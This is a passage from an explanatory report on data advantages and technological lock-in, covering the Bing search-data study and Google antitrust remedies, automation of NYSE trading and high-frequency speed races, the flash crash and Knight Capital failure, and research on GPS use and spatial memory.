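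In Valdrighi and colleagues' method, the lender states a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying and trains the model against the worst case in that range. The limit on the error from one round of training is proportional to the share of applicants refused times the width of the range. If 40 percent are refused and test loans narrow the range from 40 percentage points to 10, the product falls from 0.16 to 0.04 and the limit shrinks to a quarter. In their lending simulations, training against the worst case did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known.

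### How much more data helps

Even when a rival can see outcomes, the incumbent usually has more of them. How much that matters depends on the learning curve, which shows how the error rate changes with the number of records. A common assumption is that the error rate with n records is A·n^(−b), where A and b are positive constants. If b is 0.2, having ten times as many records multiplies the error rate by 10^(−0.2), or about 0.63.

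| Records, relative to the rival's | Error if the rival's is 10% |
|---|---|
| Same | 10% |
| 10 times | 6.3% |
| 100 times | 4.0% |
| 1,000 times | 2.5% |

A supplier with ten times as many records is 3.7 points more accurate here, a larger lead than the three points the insurance software started with. The next tenfold increase adds 2.3 points. Halving the error takes 32 times as many records, so an incumbent can work for years for an improvement that most customers would hardly notice.

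The exponent of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the best measurements of a real curve come from web search. Google handles about 90 percent of searches worldwide, and its rivals and several governments have long argued that its click records keep its share that high. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues tested this in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), using the internal logs of Microsoft's Bing. They followed 43,991 search terms that Bing had not seen in the previous year and measured how often users clicked on the top result as searches for each term accumulated. Interest in a term changes over time (people who search for a news story early are more likely to click), so they counted only changes in clicks that came from a change in the top result.

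Their formula for the click-through rate after n searches is

r = α + β·(n^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ)

where α is the starting rate and β the value of data. The exponent θ would be 0 if every search added the same amount, and 1 if every doubling did. The estimate is 0.946, with β at 0.0056. Going from 100 searches to 1,000 therefore adds about 1.8 percentage points, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 2.0. Earlier research roughly agrees. Allcott and colleagues report that He and colleagues found a gain of about 2 points between 300 and 1,900 searches, where their own curve gives 1.5, and that Schaefer and Sapi found 3 to 5 points between 1 and 5,000 searches, where it gives 6.1.

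So the gains from more data never quite stop, contrary to what Google's side has suggested, but they are small. With all of Google's data, the average rate at which Bing's users click the top result would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Even a two-point rise would remove less than 3 percent of the searches that end without such a click, whereas the illustrative curve above removes 37 percent of errors for every tenfold increase in data. The two measures differ, since a search can succeed without a click. More data may matter most for unusual searches, and 38.7 percent of Bing's searches were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year. Allcott and colleagues regard this part of their work as more speculative than the rest because it depends on strong assumptions. They also had to extend a curve measured on new search terms to popular ones, though they find its close fit to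 the data reassuring.

### Why people stay with Google

The same researchers also ran a field experiment with 2,354 desktop users, recording their searches with a browser extension. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a default search engine and helped them set it, only 1.2 percent moved to Bing. When the researchers offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58 percent accepted, and a third of those kept it afterwards, when they could switch back without losing money. Two-thirds of those who stayed said Bing was better than they had expected.

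Another group got $10 to switch to Bing for just two days. After two months, 46 percent of those who had switched were still using it. Of those still using it, 38 percent said they preferred it, and 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or were too lazy to. When the researchers made Bing's results worse for some users by reversing their order, Bing's share fell by only 3.4 points, which could have been chance.

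The researchers then simulated various policies for the US desktop market, in which they treated Google and Bing as the only choices.

| Policy | Bing's share | Gain per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | – |
| Google shares its search and click data | 11.1% | $0.01 |
| Chrome users must choose an engine | 12.4% | $0.07 |
| Users are attentive, well informed and can switch freely | 24.3% | $5.92 |
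| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 25.8% | $0.06 |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.0% | −$72.91 |

Data sharing does almost nothing in these simulations because the data improve Bing's results only slightly and users hardly react to better results that they never see. Even if users were perfectly informed, data sharing would add only about 0.1 point to Bing's share. Aridor and colleagues found in their simulations that an incumbent's reputation can protect it about as well as its data. In web search, reputation seems to matter much more than data. Microsoft supplied the logs and one of the researchers has consulted for Google in litigation, though these interests are opposed.

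The result applies to Bing, which already has a lot of data. On a nearly logarithmic curve, performance falls about two points with each tenfold reduction in data, so a newcomer with a thousandth of Bing's searches would gain several times as much from Google's records as Bing would.

### Orders to share search data

Courts and regulators have ordered Google to share data. *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* (Sharma, 2026) summarizes the American case. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in search, decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. Google must give qualified competitors part of its index of the web and some of its data on users' behavior, and it may not sign default contracts longer than a year. The judge declined to order choice screens, and Allcott and colleagues' evidence suggests they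 would have changed little. The judgment lasts six years, and most of it was to take effect 180 days after it was entered, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six-year search remedies*.

Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026) reported that in May 2026 the judge refused to suspend the data sharing while Google appeals, partly because he expected any transfer to be slow. The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as early as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Google has also complained to the trial court that the enforcers' proposed measures go beyond the original order. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, by contrast, argues that the judge cut back the plaintiffs' proposals so far that the sharing may not work, and notes that Google's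 index seems to be at least ten times the size of its nearest rival's.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act requires Google to share anonymised search data on fair terms. The European Commission set out how in a decision of July 16, 2026, and its *Alphabet specification proceedings* confirms that AI chatbots with a search function can qualify for the data. PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries from EU rivals* explains that Google's earlier dataset left out almost every rare search to protect privacy. Bing's figures show that rare searches are a large share of the total, and a small rival has the fewest records of its own for these searches. Under the new terms, Google must supply much more detail at a price based on its costs, and recipients must accept contracts and audits. IT-Online reports that the decision takes effect in January 2027, and Search Engine Land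 reports that the Commission can amend the measures later.

Neither order has run long enough to test the forecast that sharing will hardly affect market shares. The European order will be the more interesting test because its recipients include firms much smaller than Bing.

### Why data advantages are often smaller than they look

Hagiu and Wright argue in *Is knowledge power?* that people tend to overrate data as a barrier to competition. Often the data improve something that customers care little about. A television can learn what its owner watches, but people choose televisions for the picture. Learning may also stop early, as with smart thermostats, which need only a few days of one household's habits. Nest made the first one and now has several strong competitors. Old records lose value when conditions change, and rivals can copy any improvement they can see or buy substitutes for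 the data. The Tokyo start-up VAAK trained its software to spot shoplifters on 100,000 hours of shop video, which others could also obtain.

They also describe an important exception for products that are useful only when they are almost never wrong, such as collision warnings in cars. For these products, the last fraction of a percent of accuracy can be worth more than all the earlier gains, so rare cases that take millions of miles to collect become valuable. The insurance office is probably somewhere in between. Most claims are routine, so a rival could learn to handle them from a modest sample, but the expensive disputes are rare.

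Speech recognition is Hagiu and Wright's clearest example of a data advantage that disappeared. Users once had to train programs such as Dragon to recognize their voices, which made it hard to switch to another program. Developers then trained models on large collections of recordings, so that the models could recognize a new user's speech with little or no training, and many companies began to sell transcription and telephone services. They expected the same to happen in other fields.

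Their examples predate today's large language models, so they don't show how far those models have weakened incumbents. A pretrained model can read claim forms on its first day, which removes much of the advantage of having processed a million of them. But it has no record of which of this office's claims later turned out to be fraudulent, and like every other system, it has no data on how applicants the bank refused would have turned out. Pretraining should therefore help rivals most with general skills like reading or transcription, and least where the outcomes are private. The European decision includes AI chatbots, which suggests that regulators still consider Google's search data useful to firms with pretrained models.

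A rival may not need to match the incumbent's accuracy to compete for users. In the model in *A Market for Accuracy* (Einav and Rosenfeld, 2025), each user picks a provider that is right about their case, or picks at random if several are. With two providers, a provider's market share is half the sum of its accuracy and the share of cases that it alone gets right. If the incumbent is right in 88 percent of cases, the rival is right in 85 percent, and only the rival is right in 9 percent, the rival wins (85 + 9)/2, or 47 percent of users. It would win only 44 percent if it copied the incumbent exactly. Einav and Rosenfeld also find that moving first can be a disadvantage, because the second firm can build its model around the first one's mistakes.

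The model assumes that users can tell who is right about them. Borrowers come close to that, since a creditworthy person refused by one bank can apply to another. If the second bank lends, it sees whether the person repays and collects the records that the first one lacks. Selective labels therefore protect a program better inside an organisation that decides alone, such as a court or a benefits office, than in a market where rejected people can go elsewhere.

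### When software sets the standard in court

A loan is eventually repaid or not, but later events rarely prove a court ruling right or wrong. Lawyers judge a ruling by statutes, earlier rulings and ideas of fairness that change over time. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*, argues that translating legal rules into software makes them more permanent and so harder for later judges to develop. Crootof calls this technological–legal lock-in.

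In an experiment that Crootof describes, programmers translated speeding law into software that issued tickets from the same driving data. Programs written to follow the letter of the law issued 498 tickets on average, and those written to follow its intent issued 1.5. A town that installs one of these programs decides for every driver whether to enforce the letter or the intent of the law, which police officers and judges used to decide case by case.

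Judges change the common law by departing slightly from earlier decisions, and new judges bring new views. Crootof expects software that recommends rulings to discourage both. A judge who rejects a recommendation may face more criticism than one who follows it. Judges may also lose the habit of questioning the software and eventually see its way of breaking down a case as the natural one. Its past recommendations would then be the standard for judging new decisions.

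Suppose judges at first agree with a program in 80 percent of cases, and in 95 percent after some years of seeing its recommendations before they rule. If accuracy is measured by agreement with judges, the program will appear to have improved by 15 points even though it has not changed. Retraining it on the new rulings would teach it to reproduce its own earlier recommendations. The bank in the loan example could make some test loans and see whether they were repaid, but here there is no hidden outcome to uncover.

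Precedent is also slow to change, and a legislature could update a program in every courtroom overnight, which it can't do with judges. Crootof accepts that a society may sometimes want to protect a rule in this way, but doubts that anyone will reliably pay for regular updates. The argument is a prediction from 2019 that could be tested. A court could have judges decide a random share of cases before seeing any recommendation, and check whether their rulings drift from the program's over the years.

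## Algorithmic trading and the decline of the trading floor

Stock exchanges began automating work long before most insurers or courts did, and they kept detailed records of the change. Until 2006, people on a trading floor in Manhattan still handled most trades in shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Computers now match nearly all of them, although a small floor remains. Trades can't be judged correct or incorrect the way decisions on insurance claims can, so the closest equivalent to an accuracy advantage is how much less investors pay to trade.

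### What the computers took over

On the old trading floor, each stock had a dealer called a specialist, who posted the best buying and selling prices, matched most orders by hand and often traded with their firm's money. Floor brokers acted for investors. A pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares could send a broker to stand where IBM traded and buy a few at a time, to avoid driving up the price.

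Computers took over the brokers' work first. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) describes how programs came to break a large order into pieces and choose the time, price and size of each. By about 2007 algorithms accounted for a third of US trading volume, up from almost nothing ten years earlier.

The NYSE automated quoting next. Specialists' clerks had typed in each new price from opening to close and could barely keep up. In 2003 the exchange introduced "autoquote", software that published a new best price whenever one arrived. It wanted to free its staff to run a new service for very large orders. Hardly anyone used that service and the exchange dropped it in 2005, but it kept autoquote.

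Matching changed last. The NYSE began to offer fully automated access to its quotes in October 2006, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010). The SEC, which regulates US stock markets, had given it a strong reason to do so. Under the old rules, other markets had to respect a better price on the NYSE floor even if a person there needed several seconds to honor it, but a regulation the SEC adopted in 2005 removed this protection from manual quotes.

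| NYSE-listed stocks | 2005 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE's share of trading | 79.1% | 25.1% |
| NYSE's average time to fill a small order | 10.1 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| Trades per day, all markets | 2.9 million | 22.1 million |
| Average size of a trade | 724 shares | 268 shares |

Specialists' share of trading had been falling for longer. According to figures cited in *Automated Liquidity Provision and the Demise of Traditional Market Making* (Gerig, 2010), they accounted for about 16 percent of NYSE volume in January 1999 and 2.5 percent in May 2007. A handful of automated firms replaced them. Gerig's model offers one reason. A dealer loses money by trading with people who know more than the dealer does. If a program sees one investor buying while another sells, probably at least one of them has no special knowledge, so the program can offer both investors better prices than a specialist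 could.

In 2003, the NYSE floor still handled about 80 percent of the trading in NYSE-listed stocks, even though Nasdaq-listed stocks had traded on highly automated systems for years. The floor lost most of that share only after a regulator changed the rule. This order of events doesn't fit the usual account of lock-in to a machine, because any lock-in before 2005 was to the floor, and the rule change ended it.

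### A small saving, measured stock by stock

Hendershott and colleagues used the staggered introduction of autoquote to measure the value of automation. The exchange switched it on for six large stocks on January 29, 2003, for more than 200 others over the next two months, and for the rest on May 27. The researchers could therefore compare stocks that had autoquote with stocks that did not yet have it, which removes the effects of market-wide events. Electronic messages, their measure of algorithmic trading, rose by about 50 percent in the most active fifth of stocks.

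They measured trading costs partly by the effective half-spread, the gap between the price an investor gets and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices. For the largest fifth of companies, it averaged 3.67 basis points (hundredths of a percent) from 2001 to 2005, or $3.67 on a $10,000 trade. Autoquote reduced it by 0.17 basis points, or about 5 percent, which saved 17 cents on a trade of that size. The advertised gap between prices narrowed more, by 0.50 basis points from an average of 5.31.

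The researchers found no significant effect for small companies. Most of those stocks got autoquote on the last day of the rollout, which left few stocks to compare them with, and few people may have been using algorithms to trade them.

Investors got only part of the benefit. Dealers earned more revenue per trade, even after allowing for later price movements. Their losses to better-informed traders fell by more than the spread did, perhaps because algorithms could withdraw an outdated price before someone traded on it. Hendershott and colleagues suspect that there were at first too few good algorithms for competition to eliminate the extra revenue.

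The early advantage from this one change was real but modest. The whole move from people to computers saved investors a good deal more. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, judge that the move clearly reduced trading costs, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Most of the gain therefore came before the floor lost most of its business.

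### Races decided by microseconds

Once computers did the trading, firms began to compete on speed. Suppose a firm has offered to sell a share for £10.00, and public news raises its value to £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer while other firms try to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival, so if a buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains two pence at the seller's expense. Economists call this latency arbitrage.

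The fastest firm wins the same prize however small its lead. In a hypothetical example, firm A reacts in 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) and firm B in 105, and they compete in 500 races a day worth £2 each. A is 5 percent faster and collects the full £1,000 a day, while B gets nothing. If B then buys equipment that cuts its time to 95 microseconds, B collects the £1,000 instead. Both firms have now paid for equipment, but the total prize is still £1,000 a day.

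Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found this pattern in trading between a futures contract in Chicago and a fund that trades like a share, both of which track the same index of American shares. When the price of one moves, the other should follow, and a fast trader can profit before it does. According to the Richmond Fed's summary, the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but it was just as profitable. They estimated that this one type of trade was worth about $75 million a year.

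For a long time nobody could tell how common such races were, because ordinary market data leave out orders that arrive too late. Aquilina and colleagues used the London Stock Exchange's own message logs, which a British regulator had the legal power to demand. The logs cover 43 trading days in 2015 and contain 2.2 billion messages, including the failed ones.

They counted about one race a minute, or 537 a day, for a typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, the time light takes to travel 1.5 to 3 kilometers. Races made up about 22 percent of trading volume. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of them the winner was losing money a second later.

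Few firms took part. The top three won about 55 percent of races and the top six 82 percent. They also sent most of the losing messages, since the same firms race each other all day. Much of the money came from outside the group, though. The top six took about 80 percent of the offers accepted in races but supplied only 42 percent of them.

The other traders pay through wider spreads, because a firm that posts a price has to allow for the times when a faster firm will trade against that price before it can update it. Aquilina and colleagues put this cost at about half a basis point. On a £10,000 trade, an investor pays a little over £3 in effective spread, and about 53 pence of that is due to the races. Without them, trading would therefore cost about 17 percent less. The yearly total is about £60 million in Britain and, if other stock markets are similar, about $5 billion worldwide. The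 worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks in one country, and the estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

### Why winning every race is not lock-in

Speed races are winner-take-all, since a tiny lead earns the whole prize. They do not create lock-in, because the winner's advantage ends when its lead does. In the example, A's years of winning gave it no protection once B became faster. Nobody had adopted A's system in a way that made it hard to leave, and A's earlier wins did not make its next message arrive any sooner. Models of competing technologies in which early adopters settle the outcome do not describe this market.

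The cost of staying in the race could give a winner some lasting protection. The leading firms have paid for microwave links, computers inside the exchanges' buildings and, in some places, space on their rooftops, and a newcomer would have to match all of that to win anything. The London data come from a single period, so they can't show whether the same six firms were still ahead five years later.

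The rule that creates the races is a better candidate for lock-in. Exchanges already served orders in order of arrival when people did the trading, but nobody then could have made a business out of being a few millionths of a second earlier. Computers apply the rule even to differences that small. Budish and colleagues propose replacing it with frequent auctions, in which the exchange collects all orders for a short interval and matches them at one price. They suggested an interval such as one second in their 2013 paper and a tenth of a second in the published version.

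With auctions every tenth of a second, firm A's original lead of 5 microseconds would matter only if the news arrived in the 5 microseconds of every 100,000 when firm A could make the next auction and the other firm could not. That would happen once in 20,000 times. Otherwise both firms would be in time for the same auction and would have to compete on price, so most of the two pence would go to the seller.

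Aquilina and colleagues point out that the fast firms, and others who earn money from the race, have a strong incentive to oppose the reform. But continuous trading may have benefits that a study of races doesn't measure, such as being able to trade at once, and the loss per trade is small. An exchange that switched alone would also have to persuade traders to use a market that worked differently from all the others. It is still disputed whether continuous trading survives because it suits investors or because no exchange wants to move first.

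### Two months without the floor

The NYSE closed its floor on March 23, 2020, after two people there tested positive for COVID-19, but electronic trading continued. Earlier closures, after the September 11 attacks and during Hurricane Sandy, had stopped all trading on the exchange, so this was the first time the NYSE operated without people on the floor.

Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared NYSE stocks with similar stocks elsewhere, before and after the NYSE floor closed. After the closure, spreads widened and prices became less accurate. The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that pricing errors rose by 2 to 6 percent and that the comparison stocks were on Nasdaq, which has no floor. The researchers think that people on the floor pass on information that electronic systems do not carry, and that clients do better when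 they can give a broker some discretion.

The timing weakens the comparison, because the closure came in one of the most volatile months in the market's history and the pandemic may have affected companies listed on the two exchanges differently. But the researchers also studied two partial reopenings under different market conditions and still conclude that the floor helps.

Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, used the same closure and got the opposite result for the closing auction, which sets each stock's official closing price and accounts for over a tenth of all trading. Ordinary investors had to submit orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could add or cancel orders until seconds before 4:00. The exchange left the brokers' orders out of its public forecasts until 3:55.

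The auction forecasts improved while the floor was closed. At 3:55 they covered 84 percent of the shares that eventually traded, up from 56 percent before the closure, and the forecast price was about 31 percent closer to the final one. Both gains disappeared when the floor reopened on May 26. Part of the improvement was nearly automatic, because nobody could add late orders to the auction, but it still mattered to investors, who use these forecasts to decide how to trade.

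The University at Buffalo lists auctions among the things that got worse without the floor, so the two studies conflict about auctions but not about the rest of the day. Hu and Murphy accept that spreads widened, and they suggest that the brokers' privileges at the close may be partial compensation for the floor's work during the day. In July 2020 the Congressional Research Service, in *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor*, found the research mixed, which seems fair.

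People on the floor evidently still knew something useful fourteen years after matching went electronic, but it was a small amount and the exchange managed without it. The floor's closure is an odd test of skill loss because it removed the people, whereas finding out if people could run the market again would require removing the machines.

### When the machines went wrong

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Regulators traced it partly to a large investor's algorithm for selling futures contracts, which aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The same investor had spread an earlier sale of similar size over a day, with people doing part of the trading by hand.

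An algorithm that sells in proportion to trading volume can speed up its own selling. Suppose it sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If 10,000 contracts change hands in a minute, it sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then start trading contracts back and forth among themselves and volume reaches 50,000, it sells 4,500, even if no new buyers have appeared. The algorithm responds only to volume, whereas a person selling by hand would probably also have noticed the price.

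As prices fell during the flash crash, many automated firms could not tell whether their data were wrong or something terrible had happened. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that some widened their spreads and others stopped bidding. Some went back to trading by hand but could manage only a few securities, while volume rose nearly tenfold. This is the clearest evidence that people could not take over, because although the traders still knew how to trade, there were too few of them for the number of stocks and the speed of the orders.

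Regulators responded to the flash crash with trading halts and did not try to rebuild the capacity to trade by hand. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the new rules halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five. The halt gives people time to think and reset their programs, which then start again.

Knight Capital's accident happened because the firm failed to stop a machine. Knight was a broker that handled about 10 percent of US share trading. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight installed new code in late July 2012 on the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched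 it on. The old function no longer worked properly because Knight had moved the part that counted how many shares it had already bought or sold. Knight made that change in 2005, and nobody tested the function afterwards.

When the market opened on August 1, customers' orders triggered the old function. It received 212 orders and kept sending them out again because it had no check for when they were complete. In 45 minutes it made 4 million trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

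Knight's staff had chances to step in. Before the market opened, the system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the old function by name, but the e-mails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw an unusual position building up as soon as trading began, but it was in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where it came from. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for shutting the system down when it malfunctioned.

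Lost institutional knowledge about the software played a part in this. Knight had used the old function itself, but by 2012 nobody there seems to have kept track of what it did or where it remained. Practising trading by hand would not have preserved that knowledge. A written check by a second technician might have prevented the failure, as might an automatic limit on the firm's total position. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, in its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' risk controls.

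The usual backup for a failed trading system is another trading system. When a fault stopped trading on the NYSE on July 8, 2015, other exchanges took over trading in its stocks, though at a higher cost to traders. The average quoted spread for those stocks rose from 18.3 to 26.9 basis points between 11:24 and 11:43 that morning (SEC, 2016).

Returning the whole market to human traders would be far harder than replacing one exchange. In 2009, computers handled about 940 trades a second in NYSE-listed stocks, compared with about 125 in 2005. Some of that increase came from algorithms splitting orders into smaller pieces. But even at the average trade size of 2005, the 5.9 billion shares traded each day in 2009 would have required about 8 million trades, nearly three times as many as in 2005. Investors came to trade more because trading was cheap, and they now rely on it staying cheap. This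 locks markets in to automation, but on Liebowitz and Margolis's scale the lock-in is the harmless kind, since hardly anyone wants to go back.

### Leaders that fell and floors that stayed

Leading electronic trading firms have not been hard to displace. Automated firms replaced specialists within a decade. Knight, one of the largest of those automated firms, combined with GETCO, a high-speed trading firm, less than a year after its accident. Virtu, a rival, bought the combined company in 2017. Knight's customers could send their orders to another broker, so its large market share did little to protect it once it was in trouble.

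There is less evidence that speed has stopped being profitable. Budish and colleagues found that the profit per opportunity held steady through 2011, even as the time available to take it shrank. Aquilina and colleagues estimate worldwide profits of $7 billion for 2020, above their main estimate of $5 billion, although the pandemic made that an unusually busy year. Neither study deducts what firms spent on getting faster, so net profits could have fallen while gross profits grew.

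Of the 13 American stock exchanges in 2020, only the NYSE still had a trading floor. The others, including all the new ones, had chosen to operate without one, which suggests that electronic matching persists on its merits and that the floor is a holdover. The NYSE reopened its floor as soon as it could, although *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* in the Lincoln Daily News reported that the exchange had lost no significant market share while the floor was closed.

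The NYSE, which earns money from its floor traders, has published research showing that they save investors millions of dollars a day. Hu and Murphy estimate that the special orders floor brokers place in the closing auction brought the exchange an extra $52 million to $101 million in 2018. Ed Tilly, then head of the options exchange Cboe, said that a floor would close when customers no longer found it useful. That is a reasonable test if customers choose freely, but the NYSE's rules gave floor brokers almost sole access to the last ten minutes of the auction, and some customers may have used them only to get that access.

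The London Metal Exchange went further in keeping human traders. Its dealers trade copper, aluminium and other metals by shouting prices across a circle of red seats called the Ring. The exchange closed the Ring in March 2020 and proposed in January 2021 to make the closure permanent. Many users objected, and the Ring reopened in September 2021 to set the midday official prices, while the closing prices stayed electronic. The dealers had kept trading the same metals by telephone and on screens during the closure, so they had little to relearn.

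## GPS navigation and the skills and backups it replaced

London's metal dealers could go back to the Ring because they had never stopped trading, but people who navigate with the Global Positioning System (GPS) often stop doing what it replaced, such as reading maps, taking star sights or maintaining radio beacons. GPS is a group of US military satellites that broadcast precise time signals. A receiver calculates its position from the signals, and a phone or car combines that position with a digital map to recommend a route, which most drivers follow. Drivers, navies and companies that want to offer a rival map would differ greatly in how hard they found it to manage without GPS.

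### How accurate GPS became

Until 2000 the US government deliberately added errors to the civilian GPS signal for national security, a practice it called selective availability. The degraded signal was supposed to be off by no more than 100 meters 95 percent of the time, according to Inside GNSS's *Deselecting Unavailability*. The government stopped adding the errors a few minutes after midnight, Washington time, on May 2, 2000. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) confirms that the change reached every satellite at once.

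*Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares a full day of readings from a fixed station in Erlanger, Kentucky, before and after the change. On May 1, 95 percent of the readings fell within 45.0 meters. On May 3, they fell within 6.3 meters, so the area in which a user might be standing shrank to about a fiftieth of its earlier size. The station's receiver was better than most people's because it used two frequencies to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere. On its *Selective Availability* page, the government promised ordinary users accuracy of 10 to 20 meters or better. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the degradation feature, which made the decision of 2000 permanent, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *Selective Availability Feature Eliminated from GPS III Satellites*.

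An improvement this large in locating the car is more than a moderate advantage, but drivers also have to find their way, and there the advantage of GPS is much less certain. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) pooled the research on wayfinding and found a correlation of 0.07 between GPS use and performance, with a plausible range from −0.28 to 0.41, which is compatible with either help or harm. In six of nine experiments, people found their way better with GPS than the comparison group did. In a driving simulator, for instance, they made fewer errors with GPS than with printed directions. But five of those six experiments used virtual surroundings. Both experiments in which GPS users did worse took place in real surroundings, where they covered more ground and stopped more often than people with paper maps.

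### Spatial memory and sense of direction

Miola and colleagues also examined what people know about a place after travelling through it, such as the direction from one landmark to another. People who used GPS more tended to have less of this knowledge (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). Squaring these correlations gives the share of the differences between people that GPS use accounts for, about 3 and 6 percent. The researchers judged 16 of the 23 studies they included to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

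The result for knowledge depends on the type of study. All five observational studies found that heavier users of GPS knew less. Of the six experiments, in which researchers decided who would use GPS, two found that users learned less than the comparison group, two found that they learned more on at least one measure, and two found no difference. This is roughly what one would expect if people with a poor sense of direction simply use GPS more. Most of the experiments covered only a short period, though, so they are weak evidence about the effects of years of GPS use on drivers. The one that came closest compared people before and after three months and found no effect, but Miola and colleagues rated it as having a high risk of bias.

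Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, point out that the two explanations can reinforce each other. People who doubt their ability turn to GPS, practise less, and have more reason to doubt it. Huang and Vishnoi modelled the same loop, but here it can start from a lack of confidence instead of from the machine's better results.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) is the study that journalists and researchers cite most often as evidence of lasting harm from GPS use. Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 people aged 19 to 35 who drove in Montreal at least four days a week. The drivers looked for hidden objects in virtual mazes that contained landmarks such as mountains and trees. They could solve a maze by learning where each path lay in relation to the landmarks, or by memorising a sequence of turns, which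 is closer to what a driver does when following GPS. Those with more lifetime hours of GPS use drew poorer maps of the maze afterwards (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26), but they learned the mazes about as quickly as everyone else.

About three years later, 13 of the 50 came back for a retest. Those who had used GPS most in the meantime declined most at map drawing (correlation −0.52, plausible range −0.79 to −0.21). Dahmani and Bohbot conclude that GPS caused the decline, because heavy users had not rated their own sense of direction any lower than light users had. But these ratings weren't a good guide to ability in this study. They had no relation to performance in one maze, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but did worse on a later test. Weaker navigators may therefore have chosen to use GPS more. The retest is better evidence because it compares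 people with their own earlier scores, but it included only 13 people, and the researchers had not planned it when they began. Only 16 of the 55 correlations they report between GPS habits and maze results were statistically significant, though that is more than chance would produce, and all 16 were in the direction of harm.

Larger samples have not found the same thing.

| Study | People | What the researchers measured | Relation to GPS use |
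|---|---|---|---|
| Dahmani and Bohbot | 50 | Drawing a map of a virtual maze | −0.22 |
| Dahmani and Bohbot, retest | 13 | Change in map drawing over three years | −0.52 |
| Yavuz and colleagues | 822 | Wayfinding in a phone game | None significant |
| Morrissey and colleagues | 895 | Spatial and memory tests | None significant |
| Morrissey and colleagues | 895 | Self-rated orientation | Worse with more use |

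*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024) tested 822 people with a game whose scores predict how well people find their way in real places. A sample of that size would probably have revealed a correlation between GPS reliance and scores as small as 0.1. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) studied drivers with an average age of 71. Those who used GPS drove about 6,900 miles a year, against 5,500 for those who didn't, and users also drove more than non-users among the people with the weakest test scores. GPS may keep some people on the road who would otherwise have given up driving, or people who drive a lot may be more likely to buy it. If the first is even partly true, any loss of skill has to be weighed against the trips these drivers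 would not have made without GPS.

How people use GPS may matter as much as how often. Topete and colleagues' participants most often used it for arrival times and traffic, which local knowledge could not supply, while the weaker navigators relied more on turn-by-turn instructions. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a self-report measure of GPS uses*, found that people who used GPS to orient themselves felt more dependent on it but scored higher on a map test. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) cites evidence that navigation aids can preserve spatial memory if they help users build a mental map. The two mathematics assistants in the Turkish school trial differed in a similar way.

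Drivers have probably lost less skill than the more alarming accounts suggest. None of these studies retested heavy users after several months without GPS, so how quickly an adult recovers any lost skill is still unknown.

### A skill that the licensing rule kept

London has tested its taxi drivers on their knowledge of the city since 1865. To get a licence, a trainee has to learn roughly 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station, along with thousands of places of interest, and pass a series of oral exams, which drivers call "the Knowledge". The rule gives people a reason to build a skill that GPS would otherwise have made pointless for most of them.

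Woollett and Maguire (2011), in *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, followed 79 trainee London taxi drivers, all men, for three to four years. At the start, the trainees who later qualified, those who did not, and a comparison group of 31 men outside the trade did not differ in memory, intelligence or brain structure. By the end, the 39 retested trainees who had qualified had gained gray matter in the back of the hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory. The 20 retested trainees who had not qualified and the comparison group showed no change. The new drivers also did worse than the comparison group at redrawing a complicated figure from memory, so learning the city may have somewhat weakened other kinds of memory.

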